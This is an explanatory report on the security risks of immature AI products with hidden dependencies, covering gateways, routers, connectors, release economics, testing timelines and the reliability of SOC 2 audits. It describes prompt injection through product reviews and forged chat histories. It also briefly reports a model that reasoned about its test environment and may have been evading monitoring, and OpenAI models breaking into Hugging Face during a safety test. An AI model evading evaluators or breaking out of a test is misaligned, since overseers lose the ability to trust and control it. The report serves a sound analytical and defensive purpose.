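# Security risks from the rapid commercial release of immature AI systems with opaque dependencies

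## What an AI product is made of and who is exposed when a part fails

An AI product is software that depends on a trained model for its main job, such as answering questions in ordinary language. Few companies that sell AI products build every part themselves. Running a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes chips and engineers that most firms lack, so the model usually stays on a supplier's computers. Other firms send text to it over the internet and pay for the text it returns. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) calls this arrangement model-as-a-service. The seller adds its own software to the rented model, along with a good deal of software and services from elsewhere.

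Companies often sell AI products that are immature, meaning the company has not yet tested the product's security and worked out its faults in use. Buyers also often cannot see what a product depends on. A dependency is any outside component or service that a product needs in order to work, and it is opaque when the user cannot check its existence, origin, version or handling of data. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which the user does not choose. Immaturity and opacity can occur separately, but the concern here is products with both.

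### One question to a shop's assistant

Take an invented online shop that sells lamps. A customer has ordered one as a birthday present for her brother, to go straight to his flat, and it is late. She opens the chat window on the shop's website, types her order number and asks where the lamp is. The shop did not write the assistant behind that window. It rents the assistant from a vendor, a young company that went on sale after a few months' work and now serves several hundred shops. The shop is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an AI product to use, and the vendor is its supplier. The customer's question passes through these parts:

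| Part | What it can read | Credentials it holds | Who knows it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's website | The customer's message and account details | A login to the vendor's service | Everyone |
| Vendor's application | The chats of every shop it serves | A key to the gateway | The shop; the customer only if the window carries the vendor's name |
| Packages inside the application | Whatever the application can read | Whatever the application holds | The vendor's developers, for the packages they picked |
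| Gateway | Every prompt and answer | Keys to all the vendor's model suppliers | The vendor |
| Router | The full prompt and answer | Its own accounts with inference providers | The vendor |
| Inference provider | The full prompt and answer | None of the shop's, unless a prompt contains one | The router; the vendor if it looks |
| Model | The text in the prompt | None | The vendor, by the model's name |
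| Connector | Every order record that its token opens | An access token for the order database | The vendor and the shop's technical staff |

Chat windows of this kind are common on small websites. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025. Seven of the plugins run on the website's own server, and the website's owner pays for the key that gives access to the supplier's model. With the other ten, the plugin's vendor manages the key and relays messages between the website and the model supplier. This spares the owner the technical work but lets the vendor see every conversation.

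Eight of the 17 plugins stored the conversation history in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each new message, without checking whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages, including ones that appeared to come from the developer. In experiments, this made attempts to misuse the chatbot three to eight times as effective. The maker of the most widely adopted plugin fixed its product after the researchers reported the flaw, but many other plugins remained vulnerable. Some website owners were also not maintaining their chatbots. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites by hand and found a chat window on 162 of them. Of those windows, 37 gave no working answer, in 13 cases because the owner's OpenAI credit had run out.

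When the question reaches the vendor's application, the application builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and perhaps some pages from the shop's website, including product reviews. The model receives all of this as one run of text. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism to enforce a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's words and material from outsiders. Someone who writes an instruction into a lamp review may therefore get the assistant to follow it, an attack known as prompt injection. In a manual audit, Kaya and colleagues found that about 13% of e-commerce sites had already exposed their chatbots to text from third parties.

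The application itself consists largely of packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from a public package registry. A package usually runs with the same rights as the program that loads it, so the developer of a small date-formatting package, three dependencies removed from anything the vendor chose, could publish a new version that copies the vendor's keys. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats updates as a separate stage because they spread automatically, often without manual review, and a harmful one comes through a channel the recipient already trusts.

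The next part is the gateway, software that the vendor runs itself to send requests to several model suppliers. It holds the keys to all of them. An editorial at SQLServerCentral advises firms to guard a gateway as strictly as their password vault, and gives LiteLLM, which attackers have already attacked, as an example.

The vendor in the example buys access to the model through a router instead of from the model's maker. The vendor's gateway sends the question to the router, which forwards it to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells the answers. OpenRouter, a well-known router, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers and can pick the cheapest or the fastest for each request (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Encryption protects the question between companies, but each company decrypts it to handle it.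 More companies may handle the question than the vendor expects, since *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that prompts sent through such a service can pass through several layers of providers. Even the router's operator may not have the full list. In November 2026, OpenRouter announced checks of network paths to find out whether requests were going on to third parties (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

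The inference provider runs the model, and the prompt may remain in memory after the answer is finished. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) put unique markers into prompts and searched the memory of the program that served the model. Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies, and text from 11 of the 12 users who shared the program was still recoverable. The paper studied consumer software, so the numbers may not carry over to a commercial provider's machines. But they do show that a provider that promises to store nothing has to engineer its systems to keep that promise.

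The vendor also can't easily tell which model answered. Zhou and colleagues call the missing guarantee service integrity and define it by two conditions on every request. The answers must follow the same probability distribution as those of the model in the contract, within a set tolerance, and the charge must match the published price for the tokens used (the word fragments in which suppliers count text). A vendor that sees only an answer and a bill has little way to test either condition.

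*AgentProv* (2026) describes a partial check that an outside auditor can run. The auditor sends a message, uses the model's official template to calculate how many tokens it should contain, and compares the result with the number the provider reports. A consistently higher reported number indicates that the provider has added text of its own. The check works only where the auditor can reproduce the count, which was possible for 84 of the 358 endpoints OpenRouter listed.

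The model cannot open the shop's database to look up the lamp order, so its first output is a line of structured text containing a tool name and an order number. The vendor's application reads that line and runs a connector, software that gives an AI system access to another system. Connectors are often built on a standard named the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The connector presents an access token, a stored digital credential that lets one program act in another without a password, and gets back the order record with the brother's name, address and phone number. The application then adds the record to the prompt so that the model can write a sentence about the delayed parcel. It sends everything through the gateway, the router and the inference provider again, passing the brother's address through companies that neither he nor the shop could name.

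An AI system that acts through tools in this way is an agent, and its permissions largely determine how much damage a bad instruction can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If the lamp shop lets its assistant change delivery addresses, an instruction in a review might send parcels to a thief. The security company Red Canary warns in *AI infrastructure* that many organisations cannot see what data their AI systems can reach or what those systems can do.

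The vendor knows about the gateway but the shop does not, and neither may know about the inference provider. There is little evidence on how often companies have such gaps in their knowledge. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper from the company Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber-security centre at Oxford University, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain, but the survey had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations. The shop could ask its vendor for details, but it would mostly have to trust the answer. Gözüküçük-Ugurlu writes in *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains* that checks on suppliers rely largely on declarations and good faith, and concedes that auditing every supplier in depth would be too expensive to be practical.

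### Flaws, exposures and incidents

Reports about AI security often count different things under similar names. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a system that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. An exposure is a vulnerability that an attacker can reach, and an incident is one that someone has exploited.

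Suppose the vendor's gateway has a bug that makes it return its keys in reply to a certain request. While the gateway accepts connections only from the vendor's own machines, the bug is only a vulnerability. If an engineer opens the gateway to the internet for a test and forgets to close it, the vendor has an exposure. If a stranger then sends the request and gets the keys, the vendor has an incident. The eight plugins that accepted forged conversations ran on about 8,000 websites. That figure is a count of exposures and does not show how many visitors, if any, forged a conversation.

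Incidents are harder to count because stealing a prompt leaves the original in place. To detect such thefts for the security company Dragos, Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, sent AI services two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are planted secrets with no legitimate use. Any use of a token therefore shows that someone read the prompt. Moore found three breaches at providers.

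### Who can be harmed

If attackers steal the connector's token for the lamp shop's order database, the shop suffers first. It may lose sales and have to explain the theft to its customers. But the shop chose the assistant, has a contract, could have questioned the vendor before signing, and can switch vendors. The vendor's other deployers are in the same position, and if the vendor keeps all their tokens in one place, a single break-in can expose several hundred shops.

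The customer chose the shop but had no say in its assistant. She may not have noticed that the chat window belonged to another company, and she has no contract with the vendor, the router or the inference provider. Her brother has never visited the website and has no account there to close, yet a stranger may now have his address and phone number. People with no record in the database can be harmed too, for instance if the thieves also take the gateway's keys and use the vendor's paid accounts to write fraudulent messages to them.

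A third party is anyone harmed by a faulty component they neither made nor bought. The customer, her brother and the targets of the fraud are all third parties. The customer can keep passwords out of a chat window, but her brother had no similar precaution to take, so his protection depends entirely on the care of companies that owe him no service.

### Where the concern comes from

In 2023, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber-security agencies (NCSC and CISA) issued with 21 partner bodies, warned that when development moves fast, security "can often be a secondary consideration". The guidelines noted that users, including firms that build on someone else's component, usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks they take on. They therefore said that suppliers of components should take responsibility for the security of users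 further down the chain. They also asked designers to consider how a compromised component could affect wider society, which includes people like the brother. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to the guidelines, which were advisory and did not bind them.

By October 2025 official advice covered the AI supply chain itself, telling organisations to identify subcontractors as well as suppliers and to require bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 commentary by Melina Beykou for the British defence institute, put more weight on responsibility. Beykou writes that buyers have little or no insight into the components and suppliers behind an AI product, and often lack the leverage to demand it. Suppliers can reasonably answer that they are one link in a longer chain, and regulators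 struggle to set enforceable rules across borders. As a result, trust is often an unverified assumption. Batzolis and colleagues mapped three major governance frameworks onto the life of a model and found a related imbalance. Most of the required evidence concerns deployment, when regulators can see the system, but developers make the most consequential decisions earlier, when regulators see least.

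These complaints add up to a claim that four conditions together expose people who did not choose the product. On this account, companies rush products to sale without testing their security, and weak finances leave them little money for repairs. Deployers don't notice the danger because parts of the product are hidden from them, and gaps in the law mean that often nobody has a duty to check or to pay.

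Most of the security risks along the path above are older than chatbots. The lamp shop's payment system has hidden parts too, keys can be stolen and packages tampered with in any web service, and a connector's token would be dangerous there as well. AI adds a prompt in which a stranger's text can act as an instruction, and a model whose identity the buyer cannot confirm. It also gives companies a reason to send whole conversations, in readable form, through a string of intermediaries. If the older weaknesses cause most of the harm, ordinary software security and its enforcement would provide most of the protection, and rules written specially for AI would add little.

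## Why AI companies release products before they are secure

Companies sold unfinished software long before they sold AI, and economists had formally explained the practice by 2003. A company loses sales while it keeps testing, and it can repair a product after selling it. Outsiders suffer when the repairs come too late, or when someone other than the company pays for the damage before then.

### The economics of selling first

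*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; revised 2006) presents a mathematical model of how a software firm decides when to release its product and how much to invest in patches, the updates that repair faults after the sale. Waiting reduces the number of bugs but delays sales. The key assumption is that a software firm writes a patch once and copies it for almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to fix every car it has sold, so its repair bill grows with its sales.

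Arora and colleagues found that a software firm with a larger market releases its product earlier and with more bugs, because it has more reason to invest in patching and can then fix the remaining bugs cheaply. Suppose a patch costs $20,000 to write and the bug it fixes costs each customer $10. With 1,000 customers, the bug does $10,000 of damage, so the patch costs more than it saves. With a million customers, the damage is $10 million and the patch costs two cents per customer. For physical goods, they found that market size doesn't affect the choice of quality.

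Early release is not a fault in itself in this model. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer people than would benefit, and a smaller market makes waiting more attractive. During the delay, people who would gladly have used a buggy product go without one.

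The 2003 version adds a competitor. Of the two firms, the one whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can still gain because they get to use it sooner and the firm spends more on patching. Competition also affects patching after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared. They found that the time a vendor took to patch was related to the presence of both rivals and companies in other markets with the same flaw.

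This fairly optimistic view of early release holds best when the people harmed by the bugs are the ones who bought the product. Customers who expect bugs can pay less or wait, so the firm bears some of the damage through lower sales. In the lamp shop example, the customer's brother, whose address passed through the shop's assistant, was not buying anything, so he could not put this pressure on sales.

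Most AI products also run on the seller's computers rather than the customer's. In the model in *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015), a seller of hosted software does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them than a seller of installed software would, even though it bears more of the cost when the software fails. It also makes more profit, despite the higher defect costs. More defects remain after patching than in installed software, though possibly still fewer than would be efficient for society. Security flaws differ from ordinary defects, however, because attackers deliberately look for security flaws.

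### A worked example of testing time

A hypothetical example makes the effect of shifting harm onto others easier to see. The lamp shop's assistant has 40 security flaws before testing. After t months of testing, 40·e^(−t/3) flaws remain, so each month removes about 28% of those still there. Every flaw left at release causes $0.5 million of harm, and every month of delay costs the vendor $1 million.

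Let s be the share of the harm that the vendor bears itself. Its cost in millions is then

20·s·e^(−t/3) + t

The first term is the vendor's share of the harm, and the second is the cost of delay. Testing is worth continuing as long as another month saves the vendor more than $1 million, which is true until t = 3·ln(20s/3), when 6/s flaws remain.

| | Vendor bears all the harm | Vendor bears a quarter |
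|---|---|---|
| Months of testing | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Flaws at release | 6 | 24 |
| Cost of delay | $5.7 million | $1.5 million |
| Harm the vendor bears | $3 million | $3 million |
| Harm others bear | None | $9 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $8.7 million | $13.5 million |

The vendor that bears a quarter of the harm saves $1.9 million by stopping testing at 1.5 months instead of 5.7, but this adds $6.75 million to the harm that others bear. The vendor knows how many flaws remain and makes the choice that is cheapest for it. If its share of the harm fell to 15% or less, it would not test at all.

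If a rival appears and raises the cost of delay to $2 million a month, the vendor that bears all the harm cuts its testing to 3.6 months and leaves 12 flaws. The vendor that bears a quarter of it releases immediately, with all 40 flaws. Some of the extra cost of delay isn't a loss to society, because it comes from customers whom the rival serves instead.

Because the example leaves out patching, it suggests that a seller who bears more of the harm will always test for longer. In Choudhary and Zhang's model, which includes patching, the seller that hosts its software bears more of the harm and still releases earlier. Sellers have more reason to test when liability rules or contracts make them pay for harm, but less when they can repair the product cheaply after release.

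### Testing time at AI companies

The best-known evidence that AI companies have cut testing is about OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report). Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, which fits the economic model.

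*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects later figures on access times, which companies and testers had published up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research. The author spot-checked it and advises readers to check the original documents. The last two rows below come from METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time the tester had |
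|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
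| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations. Only METR's work on GPT-5 and on o3 and o4-mini, at up to three weeks each, came near that. But the table doesn't show a steady decline. Other testers of o3 had complained of having only days, so access evidently varied between testers. Many companies publish no access times, so the listed models may not be typical.

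A short testing period can prevent an evaluator from giving a formal assessment. Apollo Research, another evaluator, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, rerun them and correct their mistakes. This reduces false negatives, where the tests miss a dangerous ability. The paper adds that longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can interfere with its release schedule.

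In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had days to test models where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to "stay on their good side". METR discloses that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

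More time for testing before release would not resolve every doubt about a model. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it observed the model reasoning about its test environment. A model that improves on such tests may only have become better at evading monitoring. According to METR, ruling this out requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which conventional pre-release testing does not provide.

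These evaluators mostly test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or speed up AI research. They don't check whether the vendor's application leaks its keys or whether a connector's token opens too many records, so a company could give METR two months with its model and still sell an insecure product around it. The cuts support the view that competition shortens testing at the largest AI companies, but they are indirect evidence about product security, and weaker still about a small vendor like the lamp shop's.

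### Known flaws and the pace of release

It is hard to find clear public cases of a company launching an AI product with a specific security hole it already knew about, partly because often only the company could say what it knew. But companies commonly release products with a known kind of weakness. Prompt injection, for example, is public knowledge, and an assistant that can read product reviews is vulnerable to it. The vendor may limit what the assistant can do if someone exploits it, but cannot remove the weakness through testing.

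Many of the chatbot plugins that accepted forged conversations stayed vulnerable after Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw, which makes them closer to a case of a known flaw left unpatched. The patching model roughly predicts this for a vendor with few customers, because a fix costs a small vendor as much as a large one but protects fewer sales.

Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' general index and cost about 17% less per task. Gains of that size are enough to justify a release when rivals are close. Neon ranked third, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

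At that pace, Google released a model roughly every twelve days. The 20 business days in the European code amount to four weeks, so an outside evaluator who gave every model the full period would always have at least two evaluations running. The count doesn't show how long Google tested each model, since a large company can test several at once. Frequent releases also put pressure on the companies that buy the models. The lamp shop's vendor has to decide repeatedly whether to switch, and each switch can change how the assistant responds to a hostile review.

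### Companies that waited

Competition does not always stop an AI company from taking time for security. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the security around its model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models.

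Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused some model launches. It planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

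Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that commercial competition driving a "race to the bottom" is "very real", but argues that an opposing force can counteract it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the terms of the worked example, losing recruits and reputation makes a company bear more of the harm it causes. This is an executive's account of their own company, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, but the delay was a real cost.

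The case counts against the theory less than it first seems to. Anthropic would bear much of the damage if someone stole the weights of its best model, because the thief could run it without paying. The example predicts long testing in that situation. The delay also concerned a model that nobody could yet buy. Rojas notes that it left the products already on sale unchanged, and it had no direct effect on the security of the applications and connectors that other firms build around them.

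OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Governments can also delay a release. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). But a request to one company doesn't stop its rivals from releasing their models, and delaying a release doesn't prevent harm during testing. Axios reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken into the model store Hugging Face during a safety test.

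### The defence of early release and its limits

There is a reasonable case for releasing early. Thousands of users find flaws that a small testing team would miss, and on a hosted product one patch fixes the service for everyone. Teams that release often also get practice at it. SC Magazine's *Treat software release speed as an enabler for security* describes an organisation where only some teams completed their patching, though all had excellent engineers. The successful teams already had ways to make, test, approve and roll out releases quickly. Teams that rarely release have to ship more changes at once, so more can go wrong.

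Some evidence from ordinary software supports this. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* examined the Firefox browser's move to shorter release cycles. Users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but users ran into bugs sooner while using the program. Firefox was a mature product with an established team, so a young AI company might not do as well. The study also looked at bugs and crashes in general, and a browser crash is much easier to put right than a theft of customer records.

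Suppose the defence is right in the worked example: users report flaws quickly and the vendor's patches prevent 80% of the harm, so each flaw costs $0.1 million instead of $0.5 million. Even a vendor that bears all the harm should then release after about 0.9 months, with 30 flaws remaining. The total cost to everyone falls from $8.7 million to $3.9 million, so if patching works this well, the long testing that looked responsible earlier is wasteful.

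A single patch works this well only where the seller controls every copy. Many companies run gateways, connectors and models on their own machines and have to install the patch themselves. If half of the copies in the example were never patched, the average cost per flaw would rise to $0.3 million and the best testing time to 4.2 months.

Administrators often have good reasons to delay installing patches. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) followed two Microsoft patches that had no known issues on release. Administrators then reported problems, and Microsoft had to issue several further fixes and change its official guidance. The risks of a new patch usually become clear only as people install it on many different systems, so cautious administrators wait for others to install it first.

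Hasty patching can make this worse. Hurley (2022) lists incomplete or faulty updates from VMware, Dell and others, and quotes the analyst Jerry Murphy, who says that rapid development puts features and patches ahead of full quality assurance. A seller that relies on quick patches may therefore lead its customers to distrust them. *The Attack of the Clones* tracked new versions of ten applications on real computers around the world, and found that a computer can stay open to existing attacks even after the vendor has adopted automatic updates, for example when the default program for a certain type of file is still a vulnerable one.

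The defence also assumes that a patch exists and arrives before attackers exploit the flaw. Prompt injection has no general patch so far, only measures that make it harder or limit the damage, and attackers can exploit a flaw very quickly once it is public. A safety employee who left OpenAI in October 2026 argued that a culture of rapid development raises the risk of failures, and said that the "time for trial and error is over" (Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026)). This would be too strict as a rule for all software, since trial and error works well when a company can undo the errors.

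A patch can prevent further data theft, but it can't recover the copies that attackers already hold. If attackers steal a key from the lamp shop's vendor, the vendor can replace it the same afternoon, but if they steal the home address of the customer's brother, he would have to move house to change it.

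## How unsettled business models weaken security

A vendor needs an engineer who knows where a stolen key is to replace it the same afternoon, and the money to keep paying that engineer. A young AI vendor may not yet have found a price or a product that will keep it in business. Any loss-making software company has this problem, but an AI vendor also pays for the computing behind every answer, so its costs rise with use.

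Suppose the lamp shop's vendor charges each of 300 shops a flat $100 a month, or $360,000 a year in total, and spends $216,000 of that on models and hosting. The remaining $144,000 might pay for one experienced engineer. If shoppers chat 50% more, the bill for models and hosting rises to $324,000, leaving $36,000. The vendor could raise its price, but it might lose shops to rivals that use investors' money to sell below cost. It could instead put off spending on security or switch to a cheaper reseller, which may log the prompts.

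A company close to failure also has less to lose from a breach. A vendor that owns $2 million might face a one in ten chance of a breach that would do $20 million of harm. Spending $500,000 on security would remove the risk and prevent $2 million of harm on average. But the vendor can't pay out more than it owns, so its own average loss from the risk is only $200,000, which is less than the security would cost. This has the same effect as lowering the vendor's share of the harm in the earlier testing example.

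### Low prices, new plans and closures

One account of very low pricing concerns Delve, a startup that helps companies get through security audits. Its pseudonymous author, DeepDelver (2026), writes in *Delve* as an employee of a former client. Delve's salespeople reportedly opened at $15,000, came down to $13,000 and insisted that any lower price would mean a loss. When the client mentioned a competitor, they cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Even if everything else had been free, the client would have been paying only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver says that the test never took place and that Delve called an automated scan sufficient. The account doesn't prove that Delve sold below cost, because the talk of a loss may have been a bargaining tactic.

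Delve started with an AI tool for taking medical notes, then switched to compliance. Changing products can leave customers' data in an old product that nobody looks after, though the change isn't itself a security failure. If the lamp shop's vendor moved into answering phones, tokens for several hundred order databases might stay in an unmaintained system.

A company looking for income may also find new uses for data it already holds. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit accuse Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, of something similar. According to ComplianceHub, they allege that Mercor made its contractors run software that took random screenshots, then gave the images to unnamed companies for training models. The screenshots allegedly included third parties' medical data and confidential legal messages. ComplianceHub reports no court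 ruling on these claims. The case is only a partial example of a company changing its plans, because supplying training data was already Mercor's business.

When Humane, which made an AI pin worn on clothing, sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million in February 2025, it gave owners ten days' notice that their pins would stop connecting to its servers. It said it would delete the remaining customer data, which is the safer outcome, although owners had no easy way to check. A failing company may instead sell its customer records, which can be among its few remaining valuable assets. Closing a company also doesn't cancel the access tokens it holds for other companies' systems. If the lamp shop's vendor closed, the shop would have to remember that the vendor held a token for its order database and revoke it.

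### Young companies and older ones

Lack of money can't explain every case of weak security. Mercor was three years old and valued at $10 billion when it confirmed a major data breach, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). It had raised $350 million the previous October. One of the lawsuits that followed, which proposes to cover more than 40,000 people, alleges that Mercor did not use multi-factor authentication, encrypt sensitive data or monitor its systems for suspicious activity. Mercor could easily have paid for these measures.

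If the allegations are true, rapid growth is a more likely cause than a lack of money. Another plaintiff says that for a year she sent Mercor a tax form with her personal details each time she received new work. Sensitive records can accumulate this way faster than a company develops procedures to protect them. But the attackers got in through the LiteLLM gateway software, and the measures Mercor allegedly lacked might not have stopped them.

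The cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub, where developers store and share code, for keys and other secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes list of 50 leading private AI companies. In November 2025 it reported verified leaks at 65% of them, though these leaks aren't known to have led to security incidents. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply.

The survey included no comparison group of older firms, so it can't show whether they do better. A fair comparison would also have to account for size, since a company with more developers has more chances to leak a key. Older companies make serious mistakes too, such as the incomplete updates from VMware and Dell mentioned earlier. Their main advantage is probably having staff whose job is to answer warnings like Wiz's.

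### The market for lemons

Even a vendor that can afford good security may not earn the money back, because customers can't easily see what they are paying for. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell.

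The same can happen with AI services. Suppose a secure service is worth 100 to buyers and costs 85 to supply, while an insecure one is worth 60 and costs 50. Competition among buyers pushes the price up to what they think the service is worth. If half the sellers are secure and buyers can't tell which, they will pay 80, the average of the two values. A secure seller would lose 5 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers soon realise that only insecure services remain, and the price falls to 60.

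Buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost of security if they could have recognised which services were secure. Each secure service that disappears would have been worth 15 more than it cost to supply.

Secure sellers can stay in the market if they make up at least 62.5% of it, because the average value then reaches their cost of 85. But this is fragile, because any secure seller could earn more by quietly cutting its security. If 70% of sellers are secure, the price is 88, which gives a secure seller a margin of 3 and an insecure one a margin of 38, so a seller that switched would gain 35.

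A certificate is meant to solve this by letting buyers recognise the secure sellers. The table shows each seller's margin if a certificate costs 4.

| Situation | Secure seller's margin | Insecure seller's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can tell the services apart | 15 | 10 |
| Buyers cannot tell, and pay 80 for both | −5 | 30 |
| Only secure sellers can get a certificate | 11 | 10 |
| Anyone can get a certificate, and buyers trust it | 11 | 46 |

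A reliable certificate keeps secure sellers in business and makes security slightly more profitable than insecurity. But to deter insecure sellers from applying, the examiner must catch more than 90% of those who do, because applying costs 4 and passing lets them charge 40 more. If anyone can get a certificate, buyers who trust it pay 100 for insecure services worth 60. Once they stop trusting it, the price falls back to 80 and secure sellers leave again.

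Reputation and guarantees can also help buyers, as Akerlof noted. They work less well against data theft, which a customer may never discover or trace to a particular vendor. Even a perfect certificate would leave out harm to third parties such as the customer's brother, because the 100 and the 60 measure only the service's value to the buyer.

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is the credential that American business customers most often request from software vendors. It gives an independent, licensed accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the measures that protect the systems handling customers' data, such as removing former employees' accounts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a set period, often several months.

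In a SOC 2 audit, the company being audited describes its system and lists its controls, and the auditor has to design the tests and write the conclusions. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, stresses that a Type II report covers only specific controls over a set period and was never meant to guarantee security. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking vendors, and so has an interest in buyers wanting more than a report.

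The company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor. If its customers only ask whether it has a report, it has little reason to pay for a thorough one, and careful auditors may lose business just as secure sellers do in the lemons example. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of companies selling software for SOC 2 audits. Some of these companies promised results in weeks or even hours, and some referred clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones.

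Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that some reports were obviously templates with a different client's logo on each. The auditors in the article have a reason to criticise these cheaper services, because they compete with them. The software companies reply that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient. Auditors agree that software can save work by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems.

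### The allegations against Delve

Delve promised to use AI to get companies through such audits in days. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred clients to say that Delve had left a spreadsheet open to the public that linked to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that its links led to draft reports, and he assured clients that their audits were valid.

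In March 2026 DeepDelver, whose employer had received the email, published an analysis with help from people at other clients. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and the same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494. Chio and others describe those 493 reports as nearly identical, but the shared sentence alone doesn't establish that, because reports made with the same software could easily share a sentence. DeepDelver does claim that almost everything in the reports came from a template.

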